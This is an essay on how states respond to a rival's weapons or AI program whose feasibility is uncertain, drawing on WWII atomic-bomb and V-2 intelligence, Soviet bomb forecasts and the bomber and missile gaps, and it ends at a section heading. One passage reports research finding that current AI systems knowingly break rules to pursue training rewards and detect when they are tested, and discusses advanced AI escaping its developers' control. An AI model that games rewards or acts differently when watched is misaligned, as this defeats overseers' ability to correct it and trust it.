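# Strategic responses to a rival's AI program whose feasibility is uncertain

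## Responding before anyone knows whether a program will work

A state sometimes has to decide how to respond to a rival's expensive weapon or technology program before even the rival's engineers know whether it will work. Responding costs money, can provoke the rival, and may prove unnecessary, but waiting can leave the state unprepared if the program succeeds. Governments faced this choice over atomic bombs and missiles in the twentieth century, and the United States and China face it now over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

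Two German programs of the Second World War show that outsiders can overestimate or underestimate a rival's program. American scientists feared a German atomic bomb and urged their own government to build one first, but the German leadership decided against an effort on the American scale, according to the essay *Are you really in a race*. German long-range rockets, by contrast, met with disbelief. In November 1939 British intelligence received a document that mentioned the rockets and named the test site at Peenemünde, but many readers thought the Germans had planted it, according to R. V. Jones, the physicist who organized Britain's scientific intelligence, in *Scientific Intelligence*, published by the CIA. Germany later launched more than 3,000 V-2 rockets, according to *Miracle Weapons* in GHDI, an archive of German historical documents.

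Decision-makers who fear a rival's program may over-respond, taking expensive measures against a capability that never arrives or matters less than they feared. They may also under-respond, doing too little or acting too late, if they doubt a program that later succeeds.

### What an outside government has to estimate

An outside government needs to estimate four things. Intent is what the rival's leaders want the program for. Progress is how far the program has got and how fast it is moving. Feasibility is whether the rival can build and control the capability, and whether it would give the advantage claimed for it. Effect is the harm that a working capability would do to the outside state.

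Satellite photographs and budgets can reveal a rival's progress, and intercepted conversations can reveal its intent. This evidence cannot settle whether the program will work, because the rival does not know either. Even complete access to the program's files would yield only the rival's own estimate. Governments short of evidence often fall back on mirror-imaging, judging what a rival can or will do by what they themselves can or would do. When one state succeeds, others learn that the technology is possible, and this demonstration effect can spur programs that had stalled for lack of confidence.

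Whether a rival's program will work, whether it will give the rival an advantage, and whether the rival can control it are separate questions. A rival may build a device that works and still gain little because its opponents have a cheap way around it, as critics said of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. For missiles, the question of control hardly arose beyond accidents and unauthorized launches, which governments worried about and took precautions against. A missile whose guidance fails usually just misses its target.

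Advanced AI might act on aims that its developers never meant to give it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call this loss of control the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have. They point to current systems that knowingly break rules to pursue the rewards used in training, and that can often tell when they are being tested, but concede that nobody knows whether the goals of far more capable systems would clash with human ones. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, treat the damage from such a clash as a public harm that would fall on developer and rival alike.

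An outside government could assess a rival's missile program with a single probability that the weapon would work, because almost every kind of failure left that government safer. An AI program can also fail by producing a system that the rival cannot control. That may be the worst outcome of all, so a low opinion of the rival's competence is not reassuring.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

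Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field. Other sources define these terms differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, counts a system as superintelligent once it can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under the first two definitions, such a system might only be AGI. Two governments could therefore promise each other not to build superintelligence but mean different things by the word.

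Forecasts also vary widely. Three contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, disagree by decades. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller expected no AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, from the European arm of the American research organization RAND, considers AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many heads of leading laboratories expect performance to keep rising predictably with model size and computing power, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have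 shortened quickly and that a few researchers think AGI is already here.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. In this argument, AI systems take over most AI research. Progress then depends on the quality of the best systems and no longer on scarce human experts, so even a small lead compounds until nobody can catch up. The leader uses its systems to design and mass-produce new weapons and defenses, and at some point it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself.

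Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine, and they stress that it assumes the owners will be able to control what they build. Their extinction doctrine shares most of the same forecast but rejects that assumption. Their replacement doctrine differs from dominance largely in the forecast that AI will automate a great deal of work without letting any state prevail over the others. The policy someone favors therefore depends on which part of feasibility they doubt. Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine has a reason to race, while someone who expects AI to escape control has a reason to stop both the rival's program and their own.

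The political scientist James Fearon argues that the claim of decisive advantage is the weakest part of the argument when the rival's opponents have nuclear weapons. AGI would cancel the protection those weapons give only if it made possible a first strike that destroyed all of them or a nearly perfect defense. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. A state facing a perfect missile shield could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into the shielded country. As an example of the protection nuclear weapons give, Fearon cites North Korea, which has 2 percent of China's population but is fairly secure against invasion by anyone. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against assuming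 firm limits on what superintelligence could do, but it applies equally to confident predictions of dominance.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that even a state with a working, controllable AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, task by task and at a tolerable price. The paper argues that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

### The possible responses

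An outside government has eight broad options, and most real policies mix several of them.

- Ignore the program. This costs nothing today, and it is tempting when a capability sounds like science fiction, which is how Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to regard superintelligence.
- Watch it. CNAS wants Washington to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems.
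- Hedge, by making a limited investment that keeps a later response possible. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* justifies research on the subject in this spirit: AGI may not arrive, but a country that had assumed it away would have no ideas ready if it did.
- Respond in kind, by building the same sort of capability. This is also called a symmetric response. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
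- Build countermeasures, meaning different and usually cheaper ways to defeat the rival's capability (an asymmetric response). The "AGI Rideout" strategy from RAND belongs here. It would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop answers to AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race.
- Deny inputs. For AI this chiefly means advanced chips, which Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes to treat more like uranium.
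- Attack preventively, using force or sabotage to stop a capability before it exists. Mueller lists data centers, chip plants, power supplies and researchers among the possible targets, and the methods run from missile strikes to quiet tampering with software.
- Negotiate limits, sometimes with linkage, which makes one agreement conditional on another.

Some responses are much easier to reverse than others. A government can stop watching or cancel a small research budget, but it cannot undo an air strike, and an industry built around a crash program will resist closure. Reversibility is a large part of the advice in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser until 2025, and Tal Feldman. They describe eight possible future worlds, based on whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and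 whether China is racing for the frontier. They advise a government to pick the world it thinks most likely, test each policy against the others, and note which policies it could reverse if it guessed wrong. Export controls on chips, for instance, lose almost all their value in a world where China has developed its own alternative. They also advise intelligence agencies to look for signs of which world is coming.

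### A worked example

Looking for signs is useful only if a government can still act on them, and a small calculation shows when it can. Suppose a government thinks a rival's program has a 0.2 chance of working. If the program works and the government does not respond, it loses 100 units. A response costs 8 units and, if it starts now, averts 50 units of the loss. The government can instead wait for a test that will show clearly whether the capability works, and respond only if it does. The values below compare each choice with doing nothing.

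| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.2 × 50 − 8 | 2 |
| Wait, if a late response still averts 40 | 0.2 × (40 − 8) | 6.4 |
| Wait, if a late response averts only 5 | response not worth its cost | 0 |
| Answer now and provoke the rival, at a cost of 3 | 0.2 × 50 − 8 − 3 | −1 |

Waiting is the best choice when a late response still averts a loss of 40, even though a late response is less effective than an early one. The program has an 80% chance of failing, and if it fails, a government that waited keeps the 8 it would have spent on a response. The value of waiting is the gain from deciding after learning whether the program works, which is 4.4 in this case.

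Whether to wait depends heavily on lead time, the interval between deciding on a response and having it ready. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as a late response averts more than 18. A countermeasure that takes ten years to build will avert less than that if the rival can go from test to deployment in three. The government could then hedge by doing some preliminary work now. If that work would turn a late response that averts 5 into one that averts 40, the government should be willing to pay up to 4.4 for it.

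A larger loss favors acting early. If an early response still averts half the loss and a late one two-fifths, and the cost stays at 8, responding now is better than waiting once the loss exceeds 320. Above that point, the money saved by waiting is small compared with the extra damage that a late response fails to prevent. At a loss of 1,000, the expected net benefit is 92 for responding now and 78.4 for waiting. Claims about the program's effect therefore matter a great deal, and inflated ones do harm. In Fearon's extreme version of this point, if one may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the only rational course is to destroy all work on it at once, everywhere, by force if necessary.

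The example also assumes a clear test. Suppose instead that the test detects only half of real successes and gives a false alarm in a quarter of failures. The government would then respond 30 percent of the time, and only a third of those responses would be to real successes. Waiting would be worth 0.1 × 40 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.6, slightly less than answering now. AI looks more like this case than like a missile test. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests planning for many accumulating steps that confer power unevenly. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A government that waits for proof may therefore never see a single conclusive result.

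Kreps concludes from this that the long, murky period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, because states that cannot see what a rival has will assume the worst. Fast progress might therefore be safer than slow progress if rivals can see it. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because it tempts developers to cut corners on safety. They are worried about different parts of feasibility. Kreps's argument concerns what rivals know of each other's progress, so it offers little help to a state that mainly fears the other side will lose control of what it builds.

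Even modest harm from provocation reverses the advice to respond now. In the example, any harm above 2 makes responding now worse than doing nothing. Responding with an AI program of its own can also harm the responder, because it may lose control of its system. If that loss of control would also do harm of 100, a one-in-fifty chance of it would cancel the gain from responding now.

These odds also affect how we should judge governments afterward. On the figures in the table's first row, a government that responds now will waste its 8 four times in five and look foolish in hindsight. It was still right to act if waiting was not a real option. An over-response in the historical record is therefore evidence of a bad outcome, but only sometimes of a bad decision. Judging the decision requires asking what the government could have known and whether a later response would have come in time.

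The example's worst simplification is that it treats the rival's chance of success as fixed. The 0.2 depends partly on how hard the rival tries, and a response can change that. If responding now led the rival to redouble its efforts and raised its chance of success to 0.3, the government would expect to lose 0.3 × 50 = 15, on top of the 8 it spent on the response. That total of 23 is worse than the expected loss of 20 from doing nothing. A response might also persuade the rival to give up, or be wasted on a rival that was never racing. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use of it themselves. Game theorists, including Abraham and colleagues, model both sides choosing at once. Using such a model, Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can widen the range of cases in which both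 states prefer to pause.

The rival also has its own estimates of all these quantities, and the two sides' estimates may differ. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the technology affect the risk of war more than its true state does. A program that will never work can still provoke an attack if the other state's leaders expect it to succeed.

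## 1939 to 1949: the German atomic bomb and the V-2 rocket

The United States built its atomic bomb largely out of fear of a German program that never came close to producing one. The fear was reasonable when it began. Otto Hahn had discovered the fission of uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, had stayed in Germany. Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were extremely worried, and many people believed Germany might have a two-year lead, according to the Nuclear Museum, an American museum of nuclear history. The museum also quotes the official reasoning that to assume anything less than a full German effort "would have been unsound and dangerous".

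### The German program and what the Allies knew of it

The German army took over the uranium research when war broke out. Project scientists strongly recommended moving the work from the laboratory to industry, but around the end of 1941 the army's ordnance office refused, because the war was going badly, materials were scarce and a bomb seemed a long way off. Walker points out in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the office made this decision more than six months before Heisenberg and his colleagues met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June 1942. Heisenberg later presented that meeting as the turning point, apparently because he had played a large part in it.

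Historians still disagree about whether the German research amounted to a nuclear weapons program. Walker says it did, and that its scientists knew what they were doing. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that a German bomb program never started. Nobody in Germany produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, a short paper of March 1940 in which two refugee physicists in Birmingham worked out how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would function. Heisenberg's description of a nuclear explosive filled half a page of a 42-page report on reactors. Both sides agree that Germany made no industrial effort, which was what mattered to the Allies.

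There was some danger, though. Popp and colleagues conclude that wartime Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but that it might just have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started an aggressive project by mid-1940.

The Allies had some good evidence that Germany had not started a large bomb project. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham, read the German journals during the first years of the war and found "no crash program, no large-scale project". German physicists kept publishing throughout the war, producing some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people a bomb project could hardly have spared. Reports also came from Norway, which supplied Germany's heavy water, a material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. By the summer of 1942 the shipments were going to just two addresses, according to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a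 popular account, which suggested that the water was for experiments.

None of this was proof. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, read a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a point decisive for the American program, but he warned that the ignorance might be feigned. The Allies also did not know that Germany had no equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. Frisch and Peierls had produced theirs in a few days and had learned physics from many of the same teachers as the Germans, so it was natural to suppose Heisenberg had done the same calculation. This mirror-imaging made the German program look more dangerous than it was.

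Starting the race was still a sound decision. America's Manhattan Project, which advocates of a crash effort on AI now take as their model, needed about three years from its formal start to produce its first bombs. A government that waited for proof of a German bomb would have had no time to build its own.

### Alsos and the decision to continue

In 1943 the United States set up the Alsos mission, a military intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear work. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific head. When the Allies took Strasbourg in November 1944, Goudsmit found a large collection of papers, including correspondence with Heisenberg, as HistoryNet recounts. That month he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum.

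By then the Manhattan Project was hard to stop. Its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and its total cost would reach $2 billion. Popp and colleagues think stopping was out of the question by 1944, and the war with Japan continued after Germany surrendered.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American bomb project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He asked to leave in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its attempt, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat Account* gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who stayed. Most often, they wanted to see whether the calculations would prove right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue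 the Soviets. A single remark recorded decades later is weak evidence of American policy, but it suggests how easily a program can acquire a new purpose once the original one is gone.

Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German threat. On that view, without the threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterward. Nobody can test this, but if it is right, the 2 billion dollars spent was a small part of the consequences of misjudging the German program.

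### Why the Germans did not fear an American bomb

By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. According to Klaus Gottstein, he thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' means too, and the leading Nazi authorities accepted this. He was roughly right about Germany but wrong about the United States, which had a much larger economy and was not being bombed.

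The best evidence of what the Germans believed comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists after the war and secretly recorded them. On 6 August 1945 they learned about Hiroshima. GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records Heisenberg saying, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." Hahn had thought a bomb was twenty years off. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said they had all been convinced that nobody could finish one during the war, and Heisenberg admitted that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 workers.

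These records should be read with some care because only an English translation survives, and the speakers had reputations to protect and may have suspected the microphones. Heisenberg said in one account that when an official asked him in 1944 whether an American bomb was possible, he answered no with complete conviction, and in another that he called it absolutely possible. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* also gives some evidence of German concern, noting that Heisenberg later said worry about an American bomb had changed the Nazi government's attitude to nuclear physics.

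Still, the shock looks real, and it fits what German intelligence was asking. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, describes a set of questions that Berlin sent in early 1945 to an agent in America whom the FBI controlled. The first was about where and how the Americans were making heavy water, and how much. The Germans were relying on heavy water to build a reactor, but the Americans had already built industrial reactors that used graphite instead. None of the questions was about uranium enrichment. Wellerstein adds that the Germans thought their own research was well ahead of everyone else's and saw little reason to check.

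The mistake cost Germany little, because it surrendered before the American bomb was ready and could probably not have matched the effort anyway.

### The British dispute over the rocket

British experts made the opposite error about the V-2, and this time the reasoning is easy to follow. By June 1943 they had photographs of long objects at the Peenemünde test site. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, was sure that these could not be long-range rockets. The argument, as the military history site Weapons and Warfare reconstructs it, ran roughly as follows:

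1. The objects are about 38 feet long and 6 or 7 feet across.
2. British rockets burn cordite, a solid fuel, so a German rocket will burn something similar.
3. Solid fuel burns inside its own container, so the entire casing must withstand the pressure and has to be thick steel.
4. A rocket of this size would therefore weigh 40 tons or more, and with so much of that weight in steel it could not fly far enough.
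5. It would also need a huge gun or ramp to launch it, and the photographs show no such structure.

The second step was false, though everything after it follows well enough. Perring's *The German V2 Rocket Bomb* describes how the V-2 carried alcohol and liquid oxygen in two tanks and used pumps to feed them to the engine. Only the combustion chamber had to withstand the pressure of burning, so the rest of the rocket could be light. The whole rocket weighed about 12.5 tons at launch, and more than two-thirds of that was fuel.

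A heavy casing greatly reduces a rocket's range. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's final speed is its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight. If two-thirds of the full weight is fuel, the ratio is 3 and the logarithm is 1.1. If a heavy casing cuts the fuel to one-third of the full weight, the ratio is 1.5 and the logarithm is 0.41. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so the heavier design would fly about one-seventh as far with the same exhaust speed. Cherwell's conclusion was therefore correct for the rocket he had in mind, since a range of 200 miles would fall to 27, too short to reach London from France.

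R. V. Jones, by contrast, was uncertain what the objects were but kept an open mind, according to Weapons and Warfare, and looked for evidence of what the Germans were doing. In June 1943 British air scientific intelligence compared the photographs with reports from secret agents and prisoners of war. It concluded that the Germans had certainly been developing a long-range rocket, and that the evidence could not have been planted. But the same assessment, which GHDI reproduces, put the rocket's weight at 40 to 80 tons, three to six times the actual weight, because it based the estimate on the wrong kind of engine.

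Others who believed in the rocket also shared some of Cherwell's assumptions about it. Duncan Sandys, the minister who led the investigation, was fairly certain that the rocket was real. In August 1943 he explained its range by supposing that the Germans had found a new, very high-energy fuel. Because the rocket was so big, he also expected them to fire it from sites with railway lines and turntables, but they drove it to an open space and stood it upright. By July 1944 British officials had accepted that the engine burned liquid fuel, and Jones used figures in decoded German messages to estimate that about 1,000 rockets were ready, according to Weapons and Warfare.

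The overestimate of the rocket's weight also made the threat seem greater. British planners calculated that rockets carrying ten tons of explosive, landing on London once an hour for a month, would kill 108,000 people. The real warhead weighed about one ton. Because of one wrong assumption about fuel, some people concluded that the rocket could not exist and others that it would be catastrophic.

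Cherwell's doubts did limited damage because the government did not wait for him to change his mind. About 600 bombers attacked Peenemünde on the night of 17 August 1943, and 41 did not return. Cherwell judged the rocket's importance better than its feasibility, since the V-2 was inaccurate and did not change the outcome of the war. Germany spent around 2 billion marks on it, which Popp and colleagues estimate was as heavy a burden on its economy as the Manhattan Project was on America's, and 20,000 forced laborers died.

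### The Soviet bomb

Soviet scientists were at first as doubtful as the Germans. In February 1941, the physicist Victor Maslov urged the defense commissar to start a military nuclear program, but leading Moscow scientists strongly criticized the idea, according to the archive's introduction to *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941). According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet officials assumed that nobody could develop a fission weapon in the foreseeable future until spies reported, after the German invasion that June, that Britain and the United States were working on one.

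Georgy Flerov came to the same suspicion while reading journals in a library. He had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, and he noticed that nobody abroad was citing the work. American, British and German journals had stopped mentioning fission. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter to Physics Today, recounts that he inferred the subject had become secret and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The Germans could read the same American and British journals, but Hahn seems not to have remarked on the silence until Farm Hall.

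Flerov's inference was clever, but silence could show only that a government was hiding something, not how large it was. He also noticed German secrecy, but the German program was a modest research project, much smaller than the industry the Americans were hiding.

Stalin started a small atomic program in late 1942 or early 1943 and ordered a crash effort after Hiroshima. His response is the clearest case of the demonstration effect in the period, and Walker doubts that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort without the American example. The Soviets also had other help, including spies, captured German scientists and an official American history of the project, so the demonstration does not fully explain their speed.

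American analysts gave these advantages too little weight. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their estimates:

| Date of estimate | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
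| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged from July 1948 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949.

In June 1947, analysts used the American timeline to forecast the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. They believed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942, 31 months before their first bomb test. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". They assumed that the Soviets could not move faster than the Americans had, although the Americans had been working without knowing which methods would succeed, or whether any would.

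The later forecasts put a Soviet bomb further off because of uranium supply. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, and analysts thought the Soviets' lack of such ore would cripple them. The Soviets made do with ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

There was evidence against the geologists. In late 1946 an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Within weeks the reported output was 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal, and no other use would have needed so much. It was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors but decided that the Soviets did not have the ore to supply them. Steury reports that one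 CIA scientist blamed hubris, and suggests that analysts trained as scientists may also have distrusted information from spies. The Americans used magnesium for this step, which may have made the calcium harder to interpret.

The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the CIA followed Soviet heavy water production without knowing that the Soviets had chosen a graphite reactor. Mirror-imaging does not explain this mistake, since the Americans had also chosen graphite. The surprise Soviet atomic test of 1949 helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper calling for massive military spending, according to the National Security Archive.

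Houghton contrasts this failure with the correct American verdict on Germany in 1944. Much of the difference was due to access. Goudsmit could walk into a laboratory and read the files, while analysts of the Soviet program had to fill gaps in their evidence with their own country's experience. The same habit led Allied physicists to overrate Germany and led Heisenberg, Cherwell and the CIA to underrate their rivals, so a government could not have corrected for it by assuming that its experts were always too alarmed or always too relaxed.

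## 1955 to 1961: the bomber gap and the missile gap

American analysts had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and in the 1950s they made the opposite mistake twice. They forecast a large Soviet fleet of long-range bombers and then a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), but the Soviet Union built neither in anything like the predicted numbers. The second mistake became famous as the "missile gap", a phrase some people now use as a warning about AI.

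In both cases, American analysts misjudged how many bombers and ICBMs the Soviets would build and how soon, which depended on decisions in Moscow that the analysts could not observe. They were not mistaken about whether the weapons would work. The Soviets had a bomber that might reach the United States, and in August 1957 they tested an ICBM before the Americans had a working one.

The American intelligence agencies set out their joint forecasts in National Intelligence Estimates. The table compares some of these with what the Soviets turned out to have. The bomber forecasts come from The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) and from a comparison by the president's son in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. Most of the other figures come from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and Bird and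 Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. The table omits dissents by individual services, except in the row for August 1960.

| Date of estimate | Number projected | Projected for | Number later found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Nearly 800 heavy bombers | 1960 | At most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| November 1957 | 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers | 1960 | As above |
| December 1958 | 100–200 heavy bombers and tankers | 1960 | As above |
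| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs | Mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA) or 700 (Air Force) ICBM launchers | Mid-1963 | 91 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 ICBM launchers | September 1961 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 ICBM launchers | Mid-1963 | 91 |

### The bomber forecast

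On 13 July 1955 American air attachés watched 28 Soviet "Bison" heavy bombers fly over Moscow in formations of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets must have built about twice that many. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, explains how analysts went on to forecast about 500. They worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory from captured German aerial photographs, assumed that it ran two shifts, and applied an American rule of thumb for how quickly aircraft production speeds up with practice. They also assumed that the Soviets would soon open a second factory. The Air Force treated the resulting estimate of what Soviet industry could produce as a forecast of what it would produce.

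The figure also matched what the analysts already believed. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy the targets the Air Force assumed they had chosen, so any evidence of a force that size looked like confirmation.

CIA economists found the mistake by studying the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when each plane was built, and about as much time had passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31. The factory could hardly have built six more planes between 24 and 31 in that time, so the missing aircraft were unlikely to be somewhere else. It was building Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten.

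The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, and the argument stalled until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957. Analysts could then drop the bomber forecast without changing their view of Soviet aims, by supposing that Moscow had switched to missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number 500.

Earlier missile forecasts had been much more accurate. From 1954 until March 1957, the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Garthoff shows that after the Soviet test and Sputnik, they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. These successes proved that the Soviet missile could fly, but analysts also took them as evidence of mass production.

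### Counting missiles that nobody could find

A few Soviet ICBMs could destroy American cities, but the United States could still retaliate. With perhaps 200, the Soviets might destroy most of the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, before its planes took off.

The analysts knew little about deployment but a lot about testing, because a radar in Turkey could track Soviet launches. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas ICBM, pointed out that a missile needed about twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. A count of six was inconsistent with a forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960. The forecast was wrong, but Lanphier concluded that the CIA must be missing tests.

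Soviet testing then paused for months. Air Force analysts thought the Soviets had finished testing and started production, while the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had carried out 25 tests in all, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then. It concluded that the program was "deliberate", which ended the assumption of a crash effort. But the numbers in the next estimate were still based on factory capacity, with the low figure assuming one missile plant and the high figure two.

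*Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 estimate since published by the State Department, acknowledges that the agencies had little evidence. They had no direct evidence of the rate of missile production and could not identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They tried to calculate how many missiles Moscow would need to cripple the American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful. So they sketched three possible programs, and each agency picked the one it found most likely. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the lack of evidence was in many cases itself evidence, and that dismissing it "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

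American experience with missiles gave some support to the Army's view. CIA analysts asked contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States and estimated that a force of 500 might require up to 500,000 construction workers. An effort that large should have been hard to hide, even in the Soviet Union. The analysts were using a kind of mirror-imaging, since they assumed the Soviets would need what Americans needed, but it led them in the right direction because it concerned concrete and labor rather than Soviet aims.

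Soviet boasting made things worse. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Khrushchev also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

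### Service interests and the election of 1960

The Air Force would control any large American missile force, and a large Soviet force was a good argument for building one. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and their intelligence staffs produced the lowest estimates of Soviet missiles. Those estimates turned out to be the best, but in 1960 few people at the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the two services had such an obvious motive for keeping them low. The Navy also had a poor record, because its intelligence chief had continued to doubt the Soviet atomic bomb for years after the test. The CIA had no missile program of its own to promote, but its analysts were keen to take on military estimates, which had largely been left to the services until then.

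Lanphier took his complaint to a former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had once run the Air Force. Symington told President Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower could not explain publicly why he disagreed, because much of his evidence came from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that no one in Congress knew about. He had also asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him skeptical of claims of a missile gap.

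In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviets would probably build, rather than what they could build, as earlier estimates had. This was a clear improvement, but after two years of alarming numbers it looked like an excuse. At a Senate hearing that month, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick".

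John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, and said in October 1960 that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that the facts were kept from Kennedy until he took office. Democrats did rely on the Air Force figures, which were the highest available. In a recording quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy, by then president, discussed the "myth" of the gap with his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and joked that he was one of those who had spread it.

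### What the U-2, Corona and Penkovsky added

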